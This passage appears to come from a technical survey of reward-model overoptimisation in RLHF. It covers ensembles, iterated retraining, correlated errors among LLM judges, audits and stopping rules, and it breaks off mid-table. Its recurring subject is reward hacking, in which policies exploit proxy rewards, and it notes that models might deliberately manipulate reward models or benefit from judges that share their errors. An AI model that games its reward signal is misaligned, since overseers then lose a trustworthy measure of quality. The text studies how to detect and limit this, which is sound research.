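Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, found that reward heads on a shared backbone can match separate reward models. They used PPO to train a policy against the minimum of three heads, with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. The policy's gold reward was similar to that from three separate reward models, while a policy trained against a single model overoptimised. The shared version needed only one pass through the preference data, whereas they trained each separate model for three. However, the heads all take the same hidden features as input, so if those features do not distinguish a correct answer from a confident wrong one, the heads cannot either.

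*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) trains LoRA adapters with an extra loss term that encourages them to differ. Using adapters saves memory, but every ensemble member still has to run on every response.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, instead apply the linear allowance of Jin and colleagues to the reward model's last hidden layer. The theory assumes an infinitely wide network, so they also tested the estimate with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. The estimate rose with the difference between the proxy and gold rewards on both dialogue and summaries. Disagreement between three 3-billion-parameter models did not rise consistently with that difference on summaries, and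 using five models did not help. The 3-billion-parameter models were individually weaker, so the experiment compares methods of similar total size rather than equally good reward models.

The training method AdvPO searches within the range of uncertainty for the final-layer reward model weights that give the policy the lowest average reward. It uses one set of weights for all responses, which is less pessimistic than assuming the worst for each response separately. It also measures the policy's reward relative to a set of acceptable reference responses.

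Zhang, Ton and colleagues then trained on human preferences and judged the results with a combination of GPT-4 and human labelling. The percentages of wins, ties and losses for AdvPO were:

| Opponent | Dialogue: win / tie / loss | Summaries: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Three 3B models, uncertainty penalty | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
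| LoRA ensemble | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19 | 84 / 0 / 16 |

On summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses the reference responses. Good references therefore explain much of AdvPO's advantage, including over the two ensembles, which did not use them.

These lower-compute designs all start from one pretrained model, so they lack the variation in pretraining that made the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues more robust.

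### Four rounds of retraining

New labels can correct errors that every member shares. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit of repeatedly collecting labels and retraining the reward model. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold reward is

R = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

Four rounds would therefore add 1.39 · b · d. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining without these assumptions. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters and the same 7-billion-parameter gold model as Coste and colleagues. They ran most configurations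 with eight random seeds.

After one round, the gold reward fell below its starting level at high KL divergence, but after four rounds it stayed positive in every comparison where the policy was restarted from the reference policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results. The amount of data explains much of this, because the fourth reward model then had 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. When Wolf and colleagues kept the amount of data constant by sampling from all rounds, the results were only slightly better than with the latest comparisons alone.

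They also tried averaging the scores of the reward models from all rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, neither this nor averaging the models' weights was better than using the latest model. Wolf and colleagues note that weight averaging outperformed ensembles in WARM, a 2024 study of the method, but the models in that study had more similar training data. Here the first model had not been trained on the later policies' responses, but its score counted as much as the latest model's. With 160-million-parameter models, results improved substantially with either the mean or the minimum score, and by the fourth round they were close to those from pooling the data.

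Continuing from the previous round's policy was risky, because later rounds did not repair a policy once it had overoptimised. Its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes short rounds, but these were long enough for the policy to overoptimise in the first round. Starting each round from the reference policy was the most reliable choice, because it discarded the overoptimised policy but kept the new labels.

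### Limits of a simulated true reward

The policies and proxies in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, so applying the results to much larger models means extrapolating from trends. Some of these trends are encouraging. Larger proxies lose less from optimisation, and Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped when the proxy was nearly as large as the policy. But Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

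A larger experiment would still use a learned model in place of human judgement. Like any outside quality signal, this gold model cannot reveal errors that it shares with the proxies. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate every extra sentence by 0.1 points, a policy that adds ten useless sentences gains one point on both curves, and the plot shows an improvement with no gap between them. The proxies are likely to share the gold model's errors because they learn from its labels. Using different model families, as Aouad and colleagues did with a Llama gold model and Qwen proxies, does not prevent this.

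Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this problem in their own evaluation. They used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, to re-evaluate the policies trained with their largest reward models. PaLM 2's judgements showed more overoptimisation than the T5 gold model's, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from the reference policy.

Coste and colleagues' sample answers also contain errors that a gold score might not reflect. One prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained with PPO against a single reward model repeated several times that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub. The policies trained with the ensemble minimum and the variance penalty avoided this repetition, and Coste and colleagues describe their results as strong. But these two policies placed the airport 43 and 70 miles from the city, when the real distance is about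 14 miles.

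## Measurements of ensemble error in real reward models

In experiments with a gold reward model, researchers know the true reward because they have defined it. To measure the errors of real reward models, they need human labels, checkable answers or other models. The two most important quantities for an ensemble are the correlation between its members' errors, which limits how much averaging can help, and how closely disagreement between members tracks error, which determines whether penalising disagreement can work. The available measurements suggest that disagreement tracks error only weakly, and that averaging even a large ensemble reduces error only about as much as averaging two models with independent errors.

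### Disagreement as a sign of error

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. To build each ensemble member, they copied a pretrained language model, replaced its final layer with a randomly initialised one that outputs a reward, and fine-tuned the whole network on human comparisons of summaries. Each member trained on a different random half of the comparisons. The language models were small versions of DeepMind's Gopher, with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

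To measure error, they needed the correct probability that people would prefer one summary to another. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons, treated its predictions as correct, and trained the ensemble on labels sampled from those predictions. They then checked whether the members disagreed most on the comparisons where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13 per cent of the variation in error. Even this figure leaves out any error the ensemble shared with the model that supplied the labels.

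The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated against human labels, but disagreement among its members did not indicate which predictions were wrong.

Gleave and Irving suggest, by extrapolation, that thousands of members might give good enough estimates, which looks optimistic. A variance estimated from three normally distributed scores has a typical relative error of 100 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for 42 scores. Larger ensembles reduce this noise, which may explain much of the rise in correlation, but little noise is left to remove after 42 members. Adding members also can't reveal errors that the members share.

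They suspected that the members were too similar because all had started from one pretrained model, and proposed pretraining several models instead. Eisenstein and colleagues later did this and found that it helped, although all members still shared some faults. In many ensembles, the members still start from the same model. The ten members in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for example, are reward heads on a single Gemma model, with only 20,480 trainable weights in total.

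Disagreement was also a poor guide to which comparisons people should label. The active learning algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and selected the one rated most informative for labelling, up to a total of 4,096. Choosing the comparison with the most disagreement gave no significant gain in accuracy over choosing at random. Choosing the one with a predicted preference closest to 50 per cent did not help either, perhaps because annotators' answers on such close calls are mostly noise. In earlier work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a similar method had improved learning in about three quarters of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks.

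Gleave and Irving studied only summaries and selected from existing comparisons, though newly written pairs might have been more informative. Afrin and Shihab ran a similar experiment with direct preference optimisation, comparing prompts chosen by disagreement with prompts chosen at random. Over three training seeds, choosing by disagreement raised the score from an outside reward model by 0.023 on average, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Three seeds are too few to establish a benefit or rule one out.

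*RewardUQ* (2026) proposes a more detailed test of uncertainty estimates. Each model gives every response a reward and an interval around it, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The worst predictions are confident and wrong, because the uncertainty estimate then gives no warning. In a comparison of ensembles with Bayesian estimates from single models, the size of the underlying language model and its initial weights mattered most. Most earlier studies started from general pretrained models, and the results suggest they would have done better with models already tuned for reward modelling. These tests use fixed sets of comparisons, so they don't show whether the intervals remain reliable on the responses that optimisation produces.

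### Correlated errors in language models

Larger studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes, but they tested general language models rather than reward models trained on preferences. Their results are still relevant because developers use language models as judges to provide and check rewards.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine LLM judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives the nine judges an effective size of 2.18.

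The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 per cent of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

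Kohli also used 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models in which one response in each pair is known to be better. This task is closer to what a reward model does. The ensemble's effective size was 1.99, and its majority vote was right on 92.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 95.5 per cent for the best judge. Developers could not identify that judge without correct labels, so the result does not show that they should drop the ensemble.

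Using judges from different companies helped little. Two judges from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than two from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all combined different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective size on the main task to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to independent voting, apart from one unstable method that closed about 21 per cent on one task but did worse than plain voting on another.

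These correlations are between right-or-wrong votes, whereas the bounds use errors in continuous scores. If each wrong vote came from a normally distributed error that crossed a threshold, a correlation of 0.39 between votes would correspond to about 0.59 between the underlying errors. Nine such judges would then have an effective size of 1.6.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) covered many more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On multiple-choice questions, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They also asked 20 models to rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. This difference resembles a reward error because it is a continuous score minus a measure of the truth.

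| Source | Task | Models | Measure | Result | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Judging sentence pairs | 9 | Effective size | 2.18 | 9 |
| Kohli | Judging preference pairs | 9 | Effective size | 1.99 | 9 |
| Kim and colleagues | Answering questions, HELM leaderboard | 71 | Same answer when both wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answering questions, Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | Same answer when both wrong | 42% | 13% |
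| Kim and colleagues | Rating CVs | 20 | Correlation of rating errors | 0.65 | 0 |

The figure for CVs applies to two models of average accuracy from different companies. At a correlation of 0.65, an ensemble's effective size would not exceed about 1.5, however many models it had. The true correlation may be lower, because noise in the human ratings looks like error that the models share. The percentages in the last column for the multiple-choice tasks assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true.

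In all three datasets, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 language models with a different measure:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ corrects observed agreement, the probability that two models choose the same option, for the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. The correction matters because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on at least 81 per cent of questions by chance. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy from different developers and found higher κ among the more accurate ones. If reward models follow the same trend, replacing ensemble members with more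 accurate ones would reduce each member's error but make averaging less useful.

Goel and colleagues also had nine language models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A judge that resembles the policy or the ensemble would therefore be a poor outside check on the proxy reward.

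### Audits of reward models under best-of-n sampling

Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of actual reward models on responses to 200 prompts. Their ensembles came from five models in three families: three versions of DeBERTa, one Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and one Mistral model with 7 billion. A Llama reward model, which they kept out of every ensemble, stood in for the true reward. The ensemble chose the best of 32 responses from one of two small language models:

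| Source of responses | Ensemble | Effective size | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360M | One DeBERTa | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | Two DeBERTa | 1.10 to 1.16 | 1.00 to 1.03 | 1.64 to 1.72 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | Two DeBERTa, Gemma, Mistral | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | One DeBERTa | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Two DeBERTa | 1.09 to 1.13 | 0.87 to 1.06 | 1.44 to 1.63 |
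| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Two DeBERTa, Gemma, Mistral | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

An effective size of about 1.5 for four models implies an average error correlation of 0.52 to 0.56. At that correlation, adding more models of the same kinds could not raise the effective size above about 1.9. Going from one model to four cut the overstatement by 33 to 46 per cent but the regret by only 10 to 16 per cent. In the Gaussian example, too, averaging corrected the score more than it improved the choice. Both two-model ensembles were pairs of DeBERTa models, so the audit cannot show how much of the improvement came from using different families.

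The estimated effective size also depends on the Llama model, whose noise appears as error shared by the ensemble members. For the SmolLM2 responses, the error variance was about 1.70 for the average member and 1.09 for the four-model mean. If the Llama model's noise contributed 0.5 to each figure, the true effective size would be 1.20/0.59, or about 2.0. If the Llama model instead shares some of the ensemble's faults, the estimate of 1.5 is too high.

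To test how much the choice of outside model matters, Afrin and Shihab scored the same responses with the Llama and Mistral models. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one model must be a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts, but the data are not enough to tell which. The estimated regret on those prompts was 4.0 with one model and 7.3 with the other. Afrin and Shihab also tried a programming benchmark, where tests can check the answers, but the small language model failed every problem.

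That left mathematics as the only task with a usable exact check. For their most careful comparison, Afrin and Shihab sampled 32 SmolLM2 answers to each GSM8K problem and counted an answer as correct if its final number was right. They tested every combination of the five reward models on the same answers to 120 problems. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of these problems.

Using all five models raised the share of problems with a correct selected answer by 0.028 over the average single model (95 per cent interval 0.003 to 0.058), or about three more problems out of 120. Overstatement fell by 0.107 (95 per cent interval 0.080 to 0.139), a much clearer effect.

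No other way of combining the five models clearly selected better answers than the plain mean. The mean selected a correct answer for 12 problems. The minimum, the disagreement penalty and a weighting based on the errors' covariance each did so for 13, the CARE method of Zhao and colleagues for 11, and the best single model for 9. These differences are too small to rank the rules, though one of them could still have a useful advantage on a larger set. The rules differed more in how far they overrated the selected answer. The best single model overrated it by 0.104 more than the mean did, and only the covariance weighting overrated it no more than the mean.

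Afrin and Shihab's certificate was valid but uninformative with 80 pairs of answers. It would need roughly 100,000 pairs to be informative, but each pair must come from a separate problem, and GSM8K has fewer than 9,000 problems.

Afrin and Shihab's earlier audit with two reward models provides a rough check of the formulas. They fitted an error variance of 0.84 and a correlation of 0.65. The formula predicts a disagreement of 0.147 from these values, and they measured 0.176. The largest mean error among 32 responses averaged 1.02, well below the best-of-n bound of 2.20 calculated from the estimated variance. This does not prove that the bound applies, because real errors may have rare spikes.

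All these audits used language models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and no more than 200 test prompts. The SmolLM2 model solved only about 3 per cent of the maths problems per attempt, so a few lucky answers could change the results. Best-of-32 sampling is also mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats. The ensemble members' errors may be more strongly correlated on the responses a policy would produce after longer training.

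Measuring a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test does not replace measuring its errors during training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that, among reward models that write out their judgements as text, the most accurate one on a fixed test was not the best to train a policy against. In one run with a specially trained reward model, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, while a policy trained against the unmodified reward model had a rating of 542 at the same training step.

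### Multiple reward models in released systems

Some developers of released models have described using more than one reward model but reported little about those models' errors. Google trained its first Gemma models, described in *Gemma* (2024), with one reward function learned from human comparisons. It also had a stronger model compare the policy's answers with those of baseline models, partly to limit reward hacking.

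A year later, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) listed several rewards: weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running code, and correct answers to maths problems. Its account of the reinforcement learning stage does not give the number of averaged models or their errors. Averaging the weights also produces a single model, so training against it yields no disagreement between models to record.

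The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) is more informative because it compares scores from an optimised reward with human judgements. The Google team trained translation models on the sum of five signals:

- MetricX, a learned measure of translation quality.
- AutoMQM, a language model trained to mark translation errors as professional translators do.
- ChrF, which measures the overlap of characters with a reference translation.
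- A language model that marks phrases a native speaker would not use.
- A general reward model from the training of Gemma 3.

These signals measure partly different things, so they are not an ensemble of models for one task. The main text reports no correlations between their errors and no measure of disagreement. The team had also already used MetricX to choose the best of 128 translations for the supervised training data, so any translations it overrates could have influenced both training stages.

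After training, MetricX scores improved for all 55 language pairs in the automatic evaluation. COMET, a learned measure that the team did not use as a reward, also improved on average. Professional translators then marked errors in ten language pairs. They found the largest TranslateGemma model clearly better than the Gemma 3 model of the same size in seven pairs, about equal in the two pairs that translate into German, and worse from Japanese to English, where it mistranslated more names.

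For English to German, the error score from MetricX, one of the optimised rewards, fell from 1.63 to 1.19, an apparent improvement of 27 per cent. Human translators found no improvement, with an error score of 2.2 before training and 2.3 after. The two evaluations used different texts, and the comparison covers supervised training as well as reinforcement learning, so it cannot show that optimising the five signals caused the discrepancy.

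Developers can avoid learned rewards where exact checks exist. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes restricting reinforcement learning to prompts whose answers a program can verify, so that noise from a reward model cannot dominate training.

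## Choosing when to stop optimising

Developers who train against a learned reward can't use that reward alone to decide when to stop, because it usually keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports this pattern across alignment methods and model sizes. A stopping rule therefore needs either a limit on the reward error or a direct measurement of quality.

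### A stopping rule from a bound

If developers have an upper bound on the gap between the proxy gain and the true gain, subtracting that bound from the proxy gain gives a guaranteed minimum for the true gain. This minimum starts to fall once an extra unit of proxy gain raises the bound by more than one unit, and that is the point at which to stop optimising.

Write d for √KL, and suppose that the proxy gain is a · d. If the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter s, the gap is at most √2 · s · d, so

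true gain ≥ (a − √2 s) · d

This bound is a straight line, so it has no peak. If a exceeds √2 s, the guarantee keeps improving as optimisation continues; otherwise, the bound never guarantees any gain.

A peak appears only if the error scale grows with distance. We can check for such growth by calculating gap/(√2 d), the smallest scale for which the bound holds at a given distance. In the three-response example, where the reward model overrates the rare, useless answer C by 2 points, this effective scale is 0.12 at λ = 1, 0.23 at λ = 0.5, 0.53 at λ = 0.25 and 0.65 at λ = 0.1. It rises as λ falls because the policy produces C more often. A scale fitted to lightly optimised policies would therefore be far too small for heavily optimised ones.

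Suppose, then, that the scale at distance d is s + k · d. The bound becomes

true gain ≥ a · d − √2 · (s + k · d) · d

and it peaks at

d = (a − √2 s)/(2√2 k)

With a = 1, s = 0.2 and k = 0.05, the peak is at d ≈ 5.1, or about 26 nats. The proxy reward has then risen by 5.1 points, of which the bound guarantees 1.8. At twice that distance, the guarantee is back to zero. These inputs are only illustrative, and the peak's location is sensitive to k. Halving k would double d and quadruple the KL divergence. The effective scale also can't keep growing linearly if the error has a finite sub-Gaussian parameter, because it never exceeds that parameter (0.653 in the three-response example).

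An ensemble can supply some of the inputs. Developers can fit *a* to the logged proxy rewards. If the *J* members score on a common scale, their average disagreement divided by *J* − 1 estimates the variance that their individual errors add to the mean score. If the errors are roughly normal, tracking this quantity during training gives a rough estimate of how individual errors contribute to *s* and *k*. Errors that the members share also contribute, but estimating their contribution requires a quality signal from outside the ensemble.

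Suppose disagreement reveals only half of the error scale in the illustration, and the developer therefore uses s = 0.1 and k = 0.025. The rule then stops at d ≈ 12.1, or 147 nats. The correct bound there is −1.7, so the true reward may have fallen well below its starting value.

Stopping too early is safer than stopping too late, but it can forgo much of the available gain. A lower bound has to cover the most harmful error of a given size, and the actual error is usually less harmful, so the bound can peak before the true reward does. If the actual gap were always half the allowance, the true reward in the illustration would peak at 147 nats with a gain of 5.2 points, but the rule would still stop at 26 nats with a gain of 3.4.

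### Peaks of the fitted curves

The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describe the gold reward itself, so their peaks are estimates of the best stopping point. Setting the derivatives to zero gives:

| Method | Gold reward | Peak | Gold reward at the peak | Return to starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(a − b · d) | d = a/(2b) | a²/(4b) | d = a/b |
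| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b · log d) | d = exp(a/b − 1) | b · exp(a/b − 1) | d = exp(a/b) |

The bound in the illustration has the same form as the best-of-n curve, with a − √2 s replacing a and √2 k replacing b.

For best-of-n, developers can convert the peak into a number of draws with n ≈ exp(d² + 1), so d = 2 corresponds to about 148 draws. This equation inverts the usual formula for the divergence, which Beirami and colleagues showed is only an upper bound. The conversion still works if the researchers used the same formula to fit the curve.

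The KL at which gold reward peaks in reinforcement learning depends exponentially on a/b, so the peak is hard to locate. If a/b is 4, the peak is at about 403 nats, but if b is 10 per cent higher, it is at 195 nats. The same change lowers the KL of the best-of-n peak by only 17 per cent. But the reinforcement learning curve is flat near its top, so stopping at 195 nats when the peak is at 403 loses only about 5 per cent of the gold reward.

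The coefficients come from gold rewards, which developers don't have outside a simulation. To estimate the coefficients for a real system, developers would need human judgements of policies at several divergences, including some large enough to show the curve bending.

### A limit on the angle between the rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs only one number about the true reward. The paper covers tasks with finitely many states and actions. It describes each policy by its occupancy measure, a vector listing how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected reward is the dot product of this vector and the reward vector. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces.

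Optimisation first moves the policy through this solid in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees, this movement raises both. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each further turn reduces the proxy gain per unit of movement and increases the risk of lowering the true reward.

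The rule's input is an upper limit θ on the angle between the two reward vectors, after removing any component that no policy can affect. Let v be the change in occupancy measure between one checkpoint and the next, and φ its angle to the proxy vector r. The proxy gain per unit of movement is then |r| · cos φ. The step cannot lower any true reward within θ of the proxy if φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ. Developers should therefore stop before the first step for which

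proxy gain / |v| < sin θ · |r|

With θ = 30 degrees, they stop when a step yields less than half the proxy reward that a step of that length could yield at best. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality reversed, but its theorem has it the right way round.)

If θ is correct, the true reward never falls before the rule stops training. If the proxy gain per unit of movement also keeps decreasing during training, the chosen checkpoint has the highest worst-case true reward of any checkpoint. If θ is too small, the policy may overoptimise as badly as it would without the rule.

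Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grid worlds, random environments and decision trees, where they knew the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points, ordinary optimisation first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the two rewards were close.

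The rule has another problem when applied to a language model, because the angle weights all responses equally, however rarely the reference policy produces them. For real text, nearly all the weight would go to gibberish. The three-response example has a single prompt, so the occupancy measure is just the list of response probabilities. The mean-subtracted proxy and true vectors are (−1, 0, 1) and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). Their dot product is zero, so the angle is 90 degrees and the rule forbids any optimisation, although the KL-penalised policy can gain 0.33 points. C counts as much as A or B here, even though the reference policy produces it only once in a hundred responses.

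Weighting each response by its reference probability solves this. The cosine of the angle is then the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy, which Laidlaw and colleagues assume developers know. In the example the correlation is 0.92, so the angle is 23 degrees. If steps are small and their lengths use the same weighting, the rule stops at λ ≈ 0.49, where the true reward peaks. As with the bounds for correlated proxies, the match is exact only because there are three responses. A sample without C would give an angle of zero, so the rule would never stop.

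### Targets for the proxy reward

Developers can also stop at a chosen level of proxy reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use the term "proxy point" for the level at which the true reward peaks. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for overlap with a reference reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity as the true reward.

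One experiment first trained policies on each reward separately, without a KL penalty, and recorded the reward value at which the evaluation score peaked. It then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. The surface's highest point differed from the two separate peaks because the rewards are correlated, so raising one also changes the other. Using the reward values at that point as targets worked better than using those from the separate peaks.

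The final training run maximises closeness to the reference policy, subject to each reward reaching its target. Training adjusts the weight on each reward, raising it while the reward is below its target. One version lets the rewards exceed their targets, and the other requires them to match. Over five seeds, both versions did better than PPO with fixed weights, and the matching version was slightly better by the end. The matching version also remained more stable than PPO when training ran three times as long. Lowering the targets by 10 per cent made the score level off too low, and raising them by 10 per cent led to overoptimisation.

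Locating the proxy points took ten training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a search that adjusts the targets during a single, longer run, using occasional measurements of the true reward. It performed well with much less total computation, although it sometimes settled on a local peak. The range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started close to good targets.

The method does not guarantee that the chosen targets are right for a new reward model or task. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reimplements the method with one learned reward model, also uses a gold model to locate the proxy point.

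### Tuning best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the stopping decision is the choice of n. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, choose it from a set of responses that have both proxy and true scores. They first convert each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. The response that best-of-n selects has a percentile with density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so the average true reward is easy to calculate for any n. At a peak its derivative is zero:

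∫₀¹ r*(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Here r*(u) is the true reward at percentile u. In the three-response example, the solution is n = 7.8, which rounds to the correct value of 8. The HedgeTune algorithm solves this equation numerically.

According to a theorem in the paper, the true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. The theorem's conditions restrict how the method selects responses but allow any bounded true reward, so they are too weak to guarantee this. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the proxy score and above the 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-n then attains 0.49 at n = 1, 0.93 at n = 6, about 0.06 at n = 500 and almost 1 at n = 100,000. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the average true reward first rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. Otherwise, developers should calculate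 the true reward over a range of n instead of relying on one solution of the equation.

The size of the calibration set also limits the range of n that can be assessed, because best-of-n mostly selects from the top 1/n of scores. With 1,000 scored responses, the estimate at n = 500 depends largely on the two highest-scoring responses.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(β · score). At β = 0 this is the reference policy, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. A third option, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, best-of-Poisson nearly matches the exact KL-penalised policy, with at most 0.007 nats of extra KL divergence for the same proxy reward.

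In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues set the true reward equal to the proxy reward except among the top-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When this affected the top 5 per cent of responses, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 draws onwards. They also used the responses and gold model of Coste and colleagues, with newly trained 44-million-parameter proxies. Tuning β reached the peak gold reward and avoided the decline in cases where the gold reward rose and then fell. The best choice was β = 0 when the proxy was misleading from the start. All these results depend on having true scores for calibration.

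Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the regret of soft best-of-n, again with scores converted to percentiles. They define C_r and C* as 1 divided by the probability that the reference policy produces a top response according to the proxy and the true reward respectively. Then

regret ≤ √ε_β · (√C_r + √C*) + √(2 log(1 + (C_r − 1)/n)) + (log C*)/β

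The error term ε_β equals the mean squared error at β = 0 and rises to the largest squared error as β grows. Increasing β therefore raises the first term of the bound but lowers the last. The bound for ordinary best-of-n has no last term, but it depends on the largest error on any response. A finite β gives the smaller bound when √ε_β is far enough below the largest error to offset the last term. This condition is easier to meet when top responses are very rare, because the first term grows with the square roots of C_r and C*, while the last grows only with the logarithm of C*.

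The bound explains the trade-off, but a developer can't use it to choose β. Percentile rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 is useless. If a top response has probability one in a million under both rewards, just getting each term below 1 requires more than 1.5 million draws, a β above 13.8 and a √ε_β below 0.0005.

In the experiment, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered adversarial prompts, and a language model judged the harmlessness of the answers. With a weak reward model, harmlessness declined at large n under ordinary best-of-n, and a suitable β reduced the decline. Aminian and colleagues compared several fixed values of β, so the experiment shows that a good value existed but not how to find it without the judge.

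### Early stopping and a stronger KL penalty

In theory, a limit on the KL divergence and a penalty on it are interchangeable, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues note. But this applies to optimal policies, and a run that developers stop early hasn't reached one. Early stopping selects a policy from partway through training, whereas a penalty changes the policy that training ends with, so the two methods can produce very different responses even at the same divergence.

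The three-response example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the policy has one adjustable logit per response, and training follows the exact gradient of the proxy reward without a penalty. The gradient for a response is proportional to its probability, so C's logit hardly moves at first while B's rises quickly. The true reward peaks at about 0.99, when the KL divergence is 0.9 nats. At the same divergence, the KL-penalised policy has a true reward of only 0.70, although its proxy reward is higher (1.13 compared with 1.00). If training continues, the unpenalised policy eventually produces C almost every time.

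A checkpoint can therefore be the better policy even when another policy at the same divergence has a higher proxy reward. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward. The example doesn't show that early stopping is better in general, because responses in a neural network share parameters, and the policy may quickly learn a flaw such as favouring long answers.

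The two methods also require different monitoring. With a suitable penalty, developers can let training converge, and exactly when they stop hardly matters. Without a penalty, the policy keeps changing, so they have to save and evaluate checkpoints. The right number of steps then depends on the learning rate and batch size.

### Practical warning signs

Without the inputs for a formal rule, developers can watch for signs that the proxy has become unreliable. Each sign misses a different type of error:

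| Sign | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
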